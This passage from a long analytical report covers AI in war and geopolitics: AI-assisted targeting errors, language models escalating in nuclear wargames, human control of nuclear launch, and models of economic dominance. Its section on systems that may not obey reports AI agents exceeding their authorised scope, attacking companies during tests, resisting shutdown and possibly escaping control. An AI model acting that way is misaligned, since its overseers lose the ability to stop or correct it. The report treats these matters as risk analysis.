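The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and in July President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to a person familiar with the matter, the company has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

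The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that public reporting does not establish that AI chose the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack. Military Times describes only what Claude does in general, so it is also speculation that the model ranked this target or wrote the justification for striking it. The same article puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%, but that figure has little bearing on a target whose coordinates came from an old database entry.

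Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame, not AI. People did create the error, but the way they used the software may also be at fault. If the anonymous officials are right, Maven moved a wrong label through the process quickly, while staff had less time to check it and some wrongly assumed that the software was checking it. A slower process might also have missed the error, since the label had been out of date for about nine years and nobody had corrected it in peacetime.

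### How a war could grow

The deaths at Minab were a disaster, though not on the scale of a major war. Faster targeting could lead to a catastrophe on that scale if it drew a nuclear power into a conflict or made leaders fear that their own nuclear weapons were at risk.

Faster warfare could by itself raise the risk of nuclear escalation. Horowitz writes that leaders who expect to lose a conventional war within hours may fear having no time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They may then adopt launch on warning, or authorize commanders in advance to launch. Time pressure also makes people rely on quick, intuitive judgement. Some states run nuclear and conventional forces through the same command networks, so a fast attack on one could look like preparation for a strike on the other. But Horowitz notes that nuclear states already plan for conventional defeat, and that even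 a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence.

Misread intelligence could start a fight between states that did not want one. In the spring of 2026, during the Iran war, an American analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship's manifest. The chatbot combined secret and public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to format the findings as a standard report. By the time officials looked more closely, boarding teams were getting ready and aircraft were in the air, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

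This account rests on four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) quotes one of them as saying the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic crisis. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, neither the Pentagon nor the command where the report originated has made an official statement, and it is unclear which chatbot the analyst used. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common guidelines for catching them. The officials in this case had more time than those at Minab, because a boarding takes hours to prepare, and they used some of it to reread the report.

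Automated systems are dangerous when each side's system reacts to the other's without waiting for people. In a hypothetical example, each side's software answers every attack with 20% more force than it received. After 20 responses, the attacks are about 38 times as heavy as the first. If each response takes a day, diplomats have nearly three weeks to intervene, but if it takes a minute, they have 20 minutes. If the software instead answered with 10% less force, the fighting would die down at any speed. Automation therefore doesn't have to cause escalation, but when the systems act quickly, their response rules have to be right before the fighting starts.

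A government can blame a ship's captain who opens fire by mistake, but if its drone attacked because of a software fault, it would have little proof to show a rival that the attack was an accident. Horowitz suggests that states agree to notify each other about autonomous systems and share information on them, in an agreement modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. He expects it to work best in peacetime.

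### Crisis games played by language models

To test whether AI would escalate conflicts, researchers have had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders in invented crises. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In another study that year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

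A longer set of games followed in February 2026. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw a description of each option but no number rating how extreme it was. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident, and told only the side that had made the move.

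| Model | Nuclear alerts or threats | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages appear to count each model's 14 appearances, with a game against itself counting twice. Tactical use means firing nuclear weapons for a limited military aim, short of an all-out exchange. The 14% in the last column represents only two appearances, and in both the accident rule had turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

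The most striking result may be that no model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the last turn, and the accident rule raised this to all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had just cited the earlier restraint as a reason to expect a conventional attack. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the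 change.

These games probably reveal little about how often a real government would use nuclear weapons. Payne wrote some of the crises so that a side would lose a lot by retreating, and gave one side a leader who was willing to take risks. A single model stood in for a whole government, with no generals to object and no population to lose. All three models are also older than those on sale in late 2026. There were only 21 games, so a few different outcomes could change the rate for one model a good deal.

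The games are better evidence about how models might advise officials. If an official asks a chatbot for options in a crisis, and the chatbot never suggests a concession, the official may overlook one. Payne argues that simulations are useful only if researchers first check how closely the models' reasoning resembles human reasoning. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, where a reluctance to concede could also matter.

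### Whether AI could steady a crisis

Horowitz considers a situation strategically stable if neither side feels pressure to start or escalate a war it doesn't want. He thinks militaries have adopted too little AI in their nuclear forces for anyone to measure its effect on stability. There are sensible arguments that AI would strengthen stability and that it would weaken it, and he believes each could be right at different times.

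AI might help by recognising a missile launch sooner, which would give leaders more time to check the warning and think. Software does not get tired or angry, and mistakes by tired or angry people have caused many deaths in war. Militaries also test critical equipment strictly, and leaders have reason to be careful because they want to keep control over whether a conflict escalates.

Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when people trust a system more than it deserves. They then hand their judgement to the machine and stop looking for its mistakes, which psychologists call automation bias. In experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when completely reliable instruments contradicted it. As a technology improves,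 people may instead trust it too little and ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm. Horowitz expects experience and training to bring trust into line with performance.

Even a much better nuclear warning system could mislead its users, because most of its alarms could still be false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, and that the system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. About 1% of its alarms would then be genuine. If AI cut false alarms tenfold, that figure would rise to only about 9%, but an officer who had heard that the system was ten times better might be more inclined to believe it. Designers also have no large record of real nuclear attacks to train a system on, so they would have to use simulated data.

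Horowitz predicts that states will take fewer risks with nuclear AI the more confident they are in their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. So North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted to automate than the United States. Autocrats might also want to automate because a machine cannot disobey out of hidden opposition to the regime. If Horowitz is right, a state that uses AI to hunt a rival's submarines may push the rival towards automation, putting both at risk.

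The Iran war gives some reason to doubt that military caution will be enough. The Pentagon made Maven central to its operations within about a year, and some staff expected more of it than its maker had promised. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a military AI strategy that would "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Nuclear forces work under stricter rules than bombing campaigns do, so these habits may not spread to them. But Horowitz's case for optimism depends on armed forces testing a system before they rely on it, and at least some Central Command staff seem to have relied on a check that did not exist.

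### Human control over nuclear launch

According to Horowitz, the United States, Britain, France and China have said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States set out their position in a joint paper in 2022. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz's list does not include Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

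These are statements of policy, and outsiders cannot reliably check them because they cannot directly observe how much autonomy a system has. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain has proposed legally binding limits. States that fear losing their leaders in a sudden attack would gain the most from an automatic trigger, so they may be the least willing to agree to them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, and cite the Soviet Dead Hand as a precedent.

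Dead Hand, officially called Perimeter, was probably less automatic than its nickname suggests. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. By most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff. If nobody replied, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to broadcast the order. People would still have carried out the launch, but they would have had to trust the machine's finding that an attack had happened and that their superiors were gone.

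A government can therefore keep a promise of human control and still leave a machine with most of the influence over a decision. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction and told his superiors so. An officer with the same authority but more faith in the equipment might have reported an attack, and a human would still have made any decision to launch. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the US government came closer to addressing this problem by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

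Some leaders may want less control over retaliation, because a threat is more believable if nobody can back out at the last moment. Schwartz and Horowitz found in recent experiments that automating nuclear threats may make them more credible for this reason. But being unable to back out would also make it much harder to stop retaliation triggered by a false alarm.

### Systems that may not obey

All these dangers could arise from software that does exactly what people tell it to do. Another danger is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop or correct them.

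AI systems have already gone beyond their instructions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) cites a report that put the number of agents at nearly 700. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

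These incidents show that some of the leading developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will stay within limits. None of the systems controlled weapons, however, and the incidents do not show that the models wanted power. They also cannot be used to estimate how often a military system would disobey.

If a government gives such a system weapons, the system can do more harm before anyone stops it, and it becomes harder to stop. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 2% chance each year that a system seriously disobeys. If it plans supply deliveries, its operators might stop it in time in 99% of cases, which leaves a risk of 0.02% a year. If it commands armed drones at high speed, they might stop it in time in only 70% of cases, and the risk would be 0.6% a year, or 30 times higher. The chance of disobedience depends mostly on how the developer built the system, but the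 government decides what the system has access to. Part of the risk that the first section attributed to possession therefore depends on use.

War makes it harder to stop a system. An enemy will try to jam the radio link through which operators would send a stop command, or forge the command itself. Armed forces will therefore want weapons that keep working without the link and are slow to accept an order to shut down. A commander may also hesitate to switch off a system while the enemy's is still running. Copies of one model also share its flaws, so thousands of them might misunderstand an order in the same way at the same moment, which is unlikely to happen with human soldiers.

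Even software that works as intended can be hard to give up. Hours before the bombing of Iran began, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a dispute over the company's limits on how it can be used. According to Money.bg, the Pentagon kept using Claude in Maven and acknowledged that it depended on the system too much to stop during the conflict.

Keeping AI away from weapons would protect less against a superintelligence than against systems closer to human ability. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped control might come to dominate the world's states. It might not need a government to arm it, since it could break into military networks or persuade people to act for it. Operators have a better chance of noticing disobedience and shutting the system down when its abilities are closer to human, provided they have not already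 put it in charge of the forces they would need to do so.

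## Economic growth and control over who gets access

A state could become dominant without attacking anyone if its economy grew so much faster than the others that it could outbuild and outbid them all. Its government would use AI in laboratories, factories and offices, and decide which other countries could get access to it. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without breaking any international norms. He calls his ideas speculative, and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

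### Growth that speeds up

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially and doubled about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative size never changes. Davidson expects AGI to break this pattern, because a country could then spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. Its growth rate would rise as its economy got bigger.

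The following equation is a simple version of this idea, where Y is the size of an economy and t is time in years:

dY/dt = 0.1 × Y²

An economy of size 1 starts out growing at 10% a year, and one of size 0.5 at 5%.

| Years | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Ratio if both grew at the same exponential rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 2 |
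| 9.9 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 | 2 |

The leader's output takes five years to double for the first time, then two and a half, then one and a quarter. The follower speeds up too, but after ten years it has only reached the leader's starting size. At that point the equation gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so the equation can only describe growth until something runs short. It also leaves out trade, copying and war, and treats roads, chips and robots as one interchangeable product.

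### Whether the others could keep up

Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. So to outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output.

Davidson thinks the United States might reach that point through its lead in AI, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The American share is already a quarter, so it cannot rise eightfold. But if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 73%, close to Davidson's figure of 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

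No country makes everything it needs, however. To produce advanced chips without trade, the United States would have to recreate the work of ASML, a Dutch company that makes essential machines for printing them. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, but an economy that doubled every year would make up the loss in about 19 months. The leading country could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a deal that still let it pull ahead.

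Members of a bloc might worry about the precedent. If 51 equal partners out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from splitting off.

He is much less confident that a leader could prevent copying. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time per question, and even this made it easier to build similar systems. Foreign customers can train their own models on the answers they buy. Anyone who gets hold of a robot can take it apart. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI systems might instruct German workers to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation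 there.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The country would have to forbid its own companies from making many profitable sales. He thinks the United States and its allies are most likely to try this against authoritarian countries, by extending their controls on chip exports. A small group that had seized power might try it too. If Davidson is right, two governments with the same lead could end up in very different positions, depending on whether they let their companies sell the technology abroad.

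His second argument concerns resources that nobody owns yet, above all the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. A country with a temporary lead could build solar collectors in space before anyone else could, but it is unclear whether this would widen its lead. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new energy, particularly if others saw what was at stake, or it might get nearly all of it if the first to arrive can keep others out.

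### A model of when leads widen

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, thinks a lead could also widen without anyone planning it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a leader and a follower and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and how much hardware they have to run it. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when these gaps reinforce each other, so that the follower cannot catch up in any useful amount of time. The leader can then dominate, whether or not it intends to.

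When hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has ended, a simplified form of the model is:

dx/dt = qz − ax

dz/dt = px − bz

Here x is the gap in quality and z is the gap in use, each measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. The follower closes the quality gap at rate a by copying technology, and the gap in use at rate b by adopting it. Better technology encourages wider use at rate p, and wider use improves the technology at rate q because the developer learns from that use. If a and b are both positive, the lead closes when p × q is smaller than a × b and widens when p × q is larger.

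Suppose the leader's AI is twice as good and twice as widely used, and a and b are both 0.2. If p and q are both 0.1, then p × q is 0.01, less than the 0.04 needed, and after seven years the leader is only about 1.4 times ahead on each measure. If p and q are both 0.3, then p × q is 0.09, and after seven years the leader is about four times ahead on each. The follower copies equally fast in both cases.

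The lead can also widen through an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and the quality gap grows by itself. The model represents this with a negative value of a, and the follower then cannot make up for the gap however quickly it adopts AI. The leader can also widen its lead by spending its extra income on chips and data centres. A hardware shortage slows the leader at first, but it holds the follower back for longer if the follower cannot afford to build as much.

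Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions, including head starts of three months to two years. The lead closed in about 20% of them. In roughly 40% to 60%, depending on the head start and on how quickly investment responded, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. This would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. A shorter article by Sytsma, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

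These shares depend on how often the simulations assumed that a technological lead reinforces itself, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the parameter that controls this evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the simulations assumed self-reinforcement. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 were in this group. The gap appeared in roughly 78% of the simulations with self-reinforcement and only about 5% of those without it. Someone who gave self-reinforcement a 10% chance, but accepted all the other assumptions, would put the overall chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13%.

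Some of those assumptions also favour a widening lead. Sytsma assumes that the follower does not copy faster as the gap grows, although it would gain more by doing so, and that the two sides do not trade apart from flows of capital. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and never escapes control. Sytsma acknowledges these limits and shows that a decisive advantage remains possible even if AI replaces labour only imperfectly.

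### What spreads and what takes time

The main reason to doubt such an advantage is that past leads did not last. Britain lost its lead in industrial machinery although it tried to keep the technology at home, and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost and despite American export controls. Sytsma points out, however, that copying a model does not give a follower the data centres to run it or the businesses that know how to use it.

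The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the states that gain most from a general-purpose technology are those that get it into use across their whole economy, whether or not they invented it. A state could therefore stop rivals from copying its models and still fall behind, because its own firms were slow to use them while a country with more engineers and simpler rules made better use of weaker models.

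The need for factories, energy and materials could slow everyone's growth. An AI system could design a better power station in an afternoon, but building it would still take much longer. In the illustration above, the leader's economy grows from 10 to 100 in less than 11 months, but Sytsma estimates that a data centre takes between 15 months and five and a half years to build, and a chip factory between two and a half and six and a half years. Even smartphones, which people took up unusually quickly, needed four years to go from 10% to 50% adoption.

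Davidson thinks robots that build more robots could remove much of this delay. He estimates that physical capital might double in about a year after AGI. At that rate, it would grow 100-fold in less than seven years. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), an earlier study, gives much lower numbers. It compares an economy in which AI agents can replace human workers with one in which AI only assists them, and finds that the first grows faster by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. A country that had the median advantage to itself for 20 years would end up about 1.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, which is a large gain but not nearly enough to make other countries irrelevant.

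These estimates differ so much mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how soon machines could reproduce the physical economy, and nobody has evidence on that yet. A leading state would still have to bargain with other states if its advantage were 1.7-fold, but might not if it were 100-fold.

### Selling, rationing, hoarding and claiming

A government with a lead has to choose how much of it to share.

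| Policy | What the leader gains | What it gives up | What happens to states without frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell widely | Revenue and foreign customers | Part of its lead, through copying | They get good systems but may come to depend on them |
| Ration models and chips | Influence over who keeps up | Some sales and some trust | Their access depends on the leader's favour |
| Hoard the best systems | The largest technological lead | Most foreign revenue from those systems | They compete against tools they cannot buy |
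| Claim unowned resources | An advantage that outlasts its technological lead | Resources it could have used at home | They may find nothing left once they catch up |

A country that leads in AI can widen its economic lead by keeping the technology to itself, even if this leaves both it and its rival poorer than selling would. Suppose, with invented figures, that the two economies start out equal. If the leader sells its AI abroad, its economy grows at 10% a year and the follower's at 9%. If it hoards the AI, the rates are 7% and 3%. After 20 years, selling leaves the leader's economy at 6.7 times its original size and the follower's at 5.6 times, while hoarding leaves them at 3.9 and 1.8 times. A government would sell if it cared about its citizens' living standards, but hoard if it cared mostly about its position relative to the other country.

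The United States combines several of these policies. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Yet Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?* notes that American leadership in AI was built partly on talent from around the world. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

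The government's stated concern was security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. These events show that a government can cut off most of a model's users within hours and could do so for economic reasons too, though they don't show that Washington was trying to make its economy grow faster than the rest of the world's.

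The government rations chips more systematically. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under a rule in effect since 19 November, companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that rent out large amounts of computing power to firms with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. The United States is still trying to sell widely. In announcing the rule, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said that it wanted the rest of the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

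The November rule also abolished a category of controls on model weights that the previous administration had created and the current one had decided not to enforce. The June order was an unpublished letter to one company. A foreign buyer can therefore look up the rules for chips but has little way to predict when it might lose access to a model.

### States without frontier AI

Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that people in the 193 countries without a frontier developer have more to fear from AI than Americans do. If AI companies take over much of the economy, the US government can tax them and share the proceeds with its citizens. A government elsewhere cannot tax a company in San Francisco in the same way. Its exporters still have to compete with companies that use the best AI, and its banks face criminals who have AI.

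Leicht thinks even a short delay in access could matter. In the spring of 2026 a small group of American firms could use Mythos about two months before anyone else. A model that is a few months old is good enough for many tasks, but in cyberattack and defence or financial trading a system has to be better than the opponent's, so the second-best may lose every time. If each generation of AI also helped its users develop better products, a permanent two-month delay could add up to a considerable disadvantage.

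His main worry is that these countries would lose influence. They would have less and less that the leading countries wanted, and too little industry or military power to resist them. He does not expect the weaker countries to become poor, and they might well grow richer and healthier by today's standards. But their exports, such as Japanese machines and Milanese suits, would buy a shrinking share of what the leading countries produced.

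He also warns against self-sufficiency. A government that protects a weaker domestic AI industry forces its other companies to use inferior tools. Those companies then become less competitive and need protection themselves, which makes reopening the economy more painful. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later returned to world markets successfully, but they were growing faster than their competitors, which ageing European economies probably wouldn't be.

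One reply is that Leicht underestimates the alternatives. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported in July 2026 that US government evaluators put leading Chinese models about six to eight months behind American ones. Users can download many of these models and run them on their own computers, so no foreign government can switch them off. In mid-2026 they handled about 61% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to different models. A country could buy American AI for everyday use and keep a downloaded Chinese model as a reserve.

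This option may not last. Leicht thinks Chinese companies are moving away from releasing their models for download. None of the eight November 2026 models described in the first section can be downloaded, including Alibaba's. A country that already has a copy would keep it, but the copy would become outdated.

Davidson's argument about copying supports a more hopeful reply. If AI needs foreign workers, factories and raw materials to produce most of its economic value, the countries that have them can charge for them. When several AI companies compete to use a German factory, its owners might even capture most of the profit. Leicht agrees that such bottlenecks are valuable and advises countries to hold on to them, whether in chip equipment or medicines. But he expects none of them to last forever. A country that leads in AI and has enough robots could build the same factory at home.

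Leicht also suggests trading computing power for access. American companies are short of sites and electricity for data centres, so another country could offer both in return for guaranteed use of the models that run there. He thinks the United States would hesitate to break such a deal because it would lose computing power it had already paid for. But in June, a contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running, since the government could order the company to stop. The host country would also still need American chips, and several potential hosts now need licences for them. A deal would give both sides more to lose from an interruption, but it would not rule one out.

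### When inequality becomes a catastrophe

A gap in wealth between states becomes dangerous when the weaker state can no longer refuse what the stronger one wants. If this lasted, the weaker state's people might still hold elections, but they would have lost much of their ability to decide how they live. Even a very large gap is not in itself a catastrophe. New Zealand's economy is roughly a hundredth the size of the American one, and New Zealanders still govern themselves.

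Dependence on foreign AI could bring this about. Suppose a country runs its tax office, hospitals and power grid on a foreign model, and these services could manage for two weeks without it. If a replacement takes six months to install, the government may give in to demands before anyone threatens to cut off access. If it has a tested reserve that it can switch on within a week, it can refuse and accept somewhat worse service. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer too if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. That risk may restrain a leading country that needs foreign revenue, but it would matter less to one whose economy had outgrown everyone else's.

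Nuclear weapons would let some states refuse even if they were much poorer, but a big enough economic lead could weaken that protection. In Pimpale's missile-defence illustration, the defender has a tenfold cost disadvantage. A defender with 100 times its opponent's income could still keep up by spending 1% of its income when the opponent spends 10%. Money alone would not find submarines or guarantee that the interceptors worked, but it would pay for many attempts at both. A state could therefore acquire much of what it needed for a disarming strike as a by-product of growth.

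A lead in technology alone might be temporary. Once the leader had made most of the possible discoveries, its growth would slow and the others could catch up by copying. Davidson points out that a claim to resources in space could prevent them from catching up. If the leader held 90% of the solar system's energy, the others might eventually have equally good technology but only a ninth as much energy. This would be lock-in, an arrangement that is very hard to reverse. The result might still be only unequal if the others had enough energy to live well and defend themselves, but it would be a catastrophe if the leader could also decide how they were governed.

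A rival might go to war to avoid ending up in that position, a possibility Davidson deliberately leaves out of his analysis. Sytsma's simulations suggest why the rival might not want to wait. Sytsma tested a strong package of measures to slow the leader's research and limit its hardware, starting when the leader's income was already five times the follower's. Without an intelligence explosion, the measures prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases that would otherwise have reached one. With an intelligence explosion, they worked in only 12%, although starting earlier helped. A country with a fifth of the leader's income probably could not impose such measures peacefully unless it controlled something the leader needed, such as the supply of chips.

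## Threats and pressure against other states

A government with a large lead in AI could try to get its way by threatening other states instead of fighting or outgrowing them. Warning a neighbour not to invade an island is deterrence, a threat meant to stop an action. Threatening the neighbour to make it leave after it has taken the island is compellence, a threat meant to force an action. Downes and Glaser (2024) note in *Compelling with the Bomb* that both theory and evidence suggest compellence is harder than deterrence. The target usually has to give up something it already has, and people try harder to avoid losses than to make gains, as Perkovich (2017) points out in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*.

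### A demand, a threat and an assurance

To compel another state, a government has to tell it what to do, convince it that it will be punished if it refuses, and convince it that it will not be punished if it complies. Governments tend to neglect the last step. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a gunman who says "one more step and I shoot". A victim who expects to be shot anyway has no reason to stop.

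In a simple model, a target complies if

(p − q) × H > c

c is the target's loss from complying, H is the harm from punishment, p is the chance of punishment if the target refuses, and q is the chance of punishment if it complies. In this invented example, H is 100 and c is 30.

| Coercer | p | q | (p − q) × H | Target's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat stronger than the target | 60% | 10% | 50 | Comply |
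| Overwhelmingly stronger | 95% | 70% | 25 | Refuse |

The stronger state's threat is much more believable, but the target refuses because it expects to suffer either way. The stronger state could still succeed by threatening something twice as bad, which would raise the 25 to 50.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, explain why a more powerful state would be more likely to make further demands after a concession. A state that would easily win a war risks little by demanding more, and its target knows this. In 2018 they presented 1,028 Americans with an imaginary dispute with China, and varied how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint after an earlier concession. When China was more powerful, respondents found its threats more believable and its promises less believable. The researchers don't claim to know which effect is larger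 in general. Respondents were more willing to give in when they believed both the threats and the promises, and a record of restraint made the promises more believable. The respondents were ordinary citizens, not leaders whose country was at stake, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

The United States has had this problem. In 2002 and 2003 it demanded that Saddam Hussein give up forbidden weapons but would not promise that he could stay in power if he did. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi received such assurances before he dismantled his nuclear programme, but the United States intervened against his regime in 2011.

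A target may also have more ordinary reasons to expect punishment after it complies, according to *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025). The coercer may have other demands, another state may impose its own punishment, or the concession itself may reveal a new offence. Pauly advises coercers to tie each punishment to a single demand, so that a target that concedes on one issue gets some relief. He also reports that American threats have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how researchers count, and that stronger states in general have succeeded 36% of the time.

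*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) offers another explanation for these low rates. Weak states may refuse demands to gain a reputation for toughness, which could discourage later demands. A strong state could compensate the target for its loss of reputation with a smaller demand or a side payment, but Sechser argues that being strong makes it harder for the state to judge how much to offer.

### The American nuclear monopoly

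From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It could have threatened the Soviet Union with atomic attack unless the Soviets left eastern Europe or stopped working on their own bomb. It could also have attacked without making any demand.

Several officials favoured an attack. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a classified memo in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war, fought largely with nuclear weapons. In 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States redefine aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to President Truman and marked this recommendation for his attention. Two of the most public appeals came in 1950, after the US nuclear monopoly had ended. The navy secretary, Francis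 Matthews, said the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and General Orvil Anderson lost his post as head of the Air War College after recommending preventive war in an interview.

The United States also offered to give up its atomic weapons. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic work and carry out inspections. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and the plan failed. Stalin would have had to open his country to inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs, and he had little reason to trust that it would then give them up.

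Truman never issued an atomic ultimatum to the Soviet Union. He suggested in his memoirs that a threat to use the bomb had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, but Perkovich writes that Truman made no such threat.

The American nuclear monopoly may still have made Stalin more careful. Avey (2019), in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, notes that Stalin gave up his request for an occupation zone in Japan and did not press his claims on the Turkish Straits. In June 1948 Stalin cut the land routes between Berlin and the western zones of Germany. When the Americans got around the blockade, he accepted defeat, although his army could have taken the city. Avey admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered a nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin.

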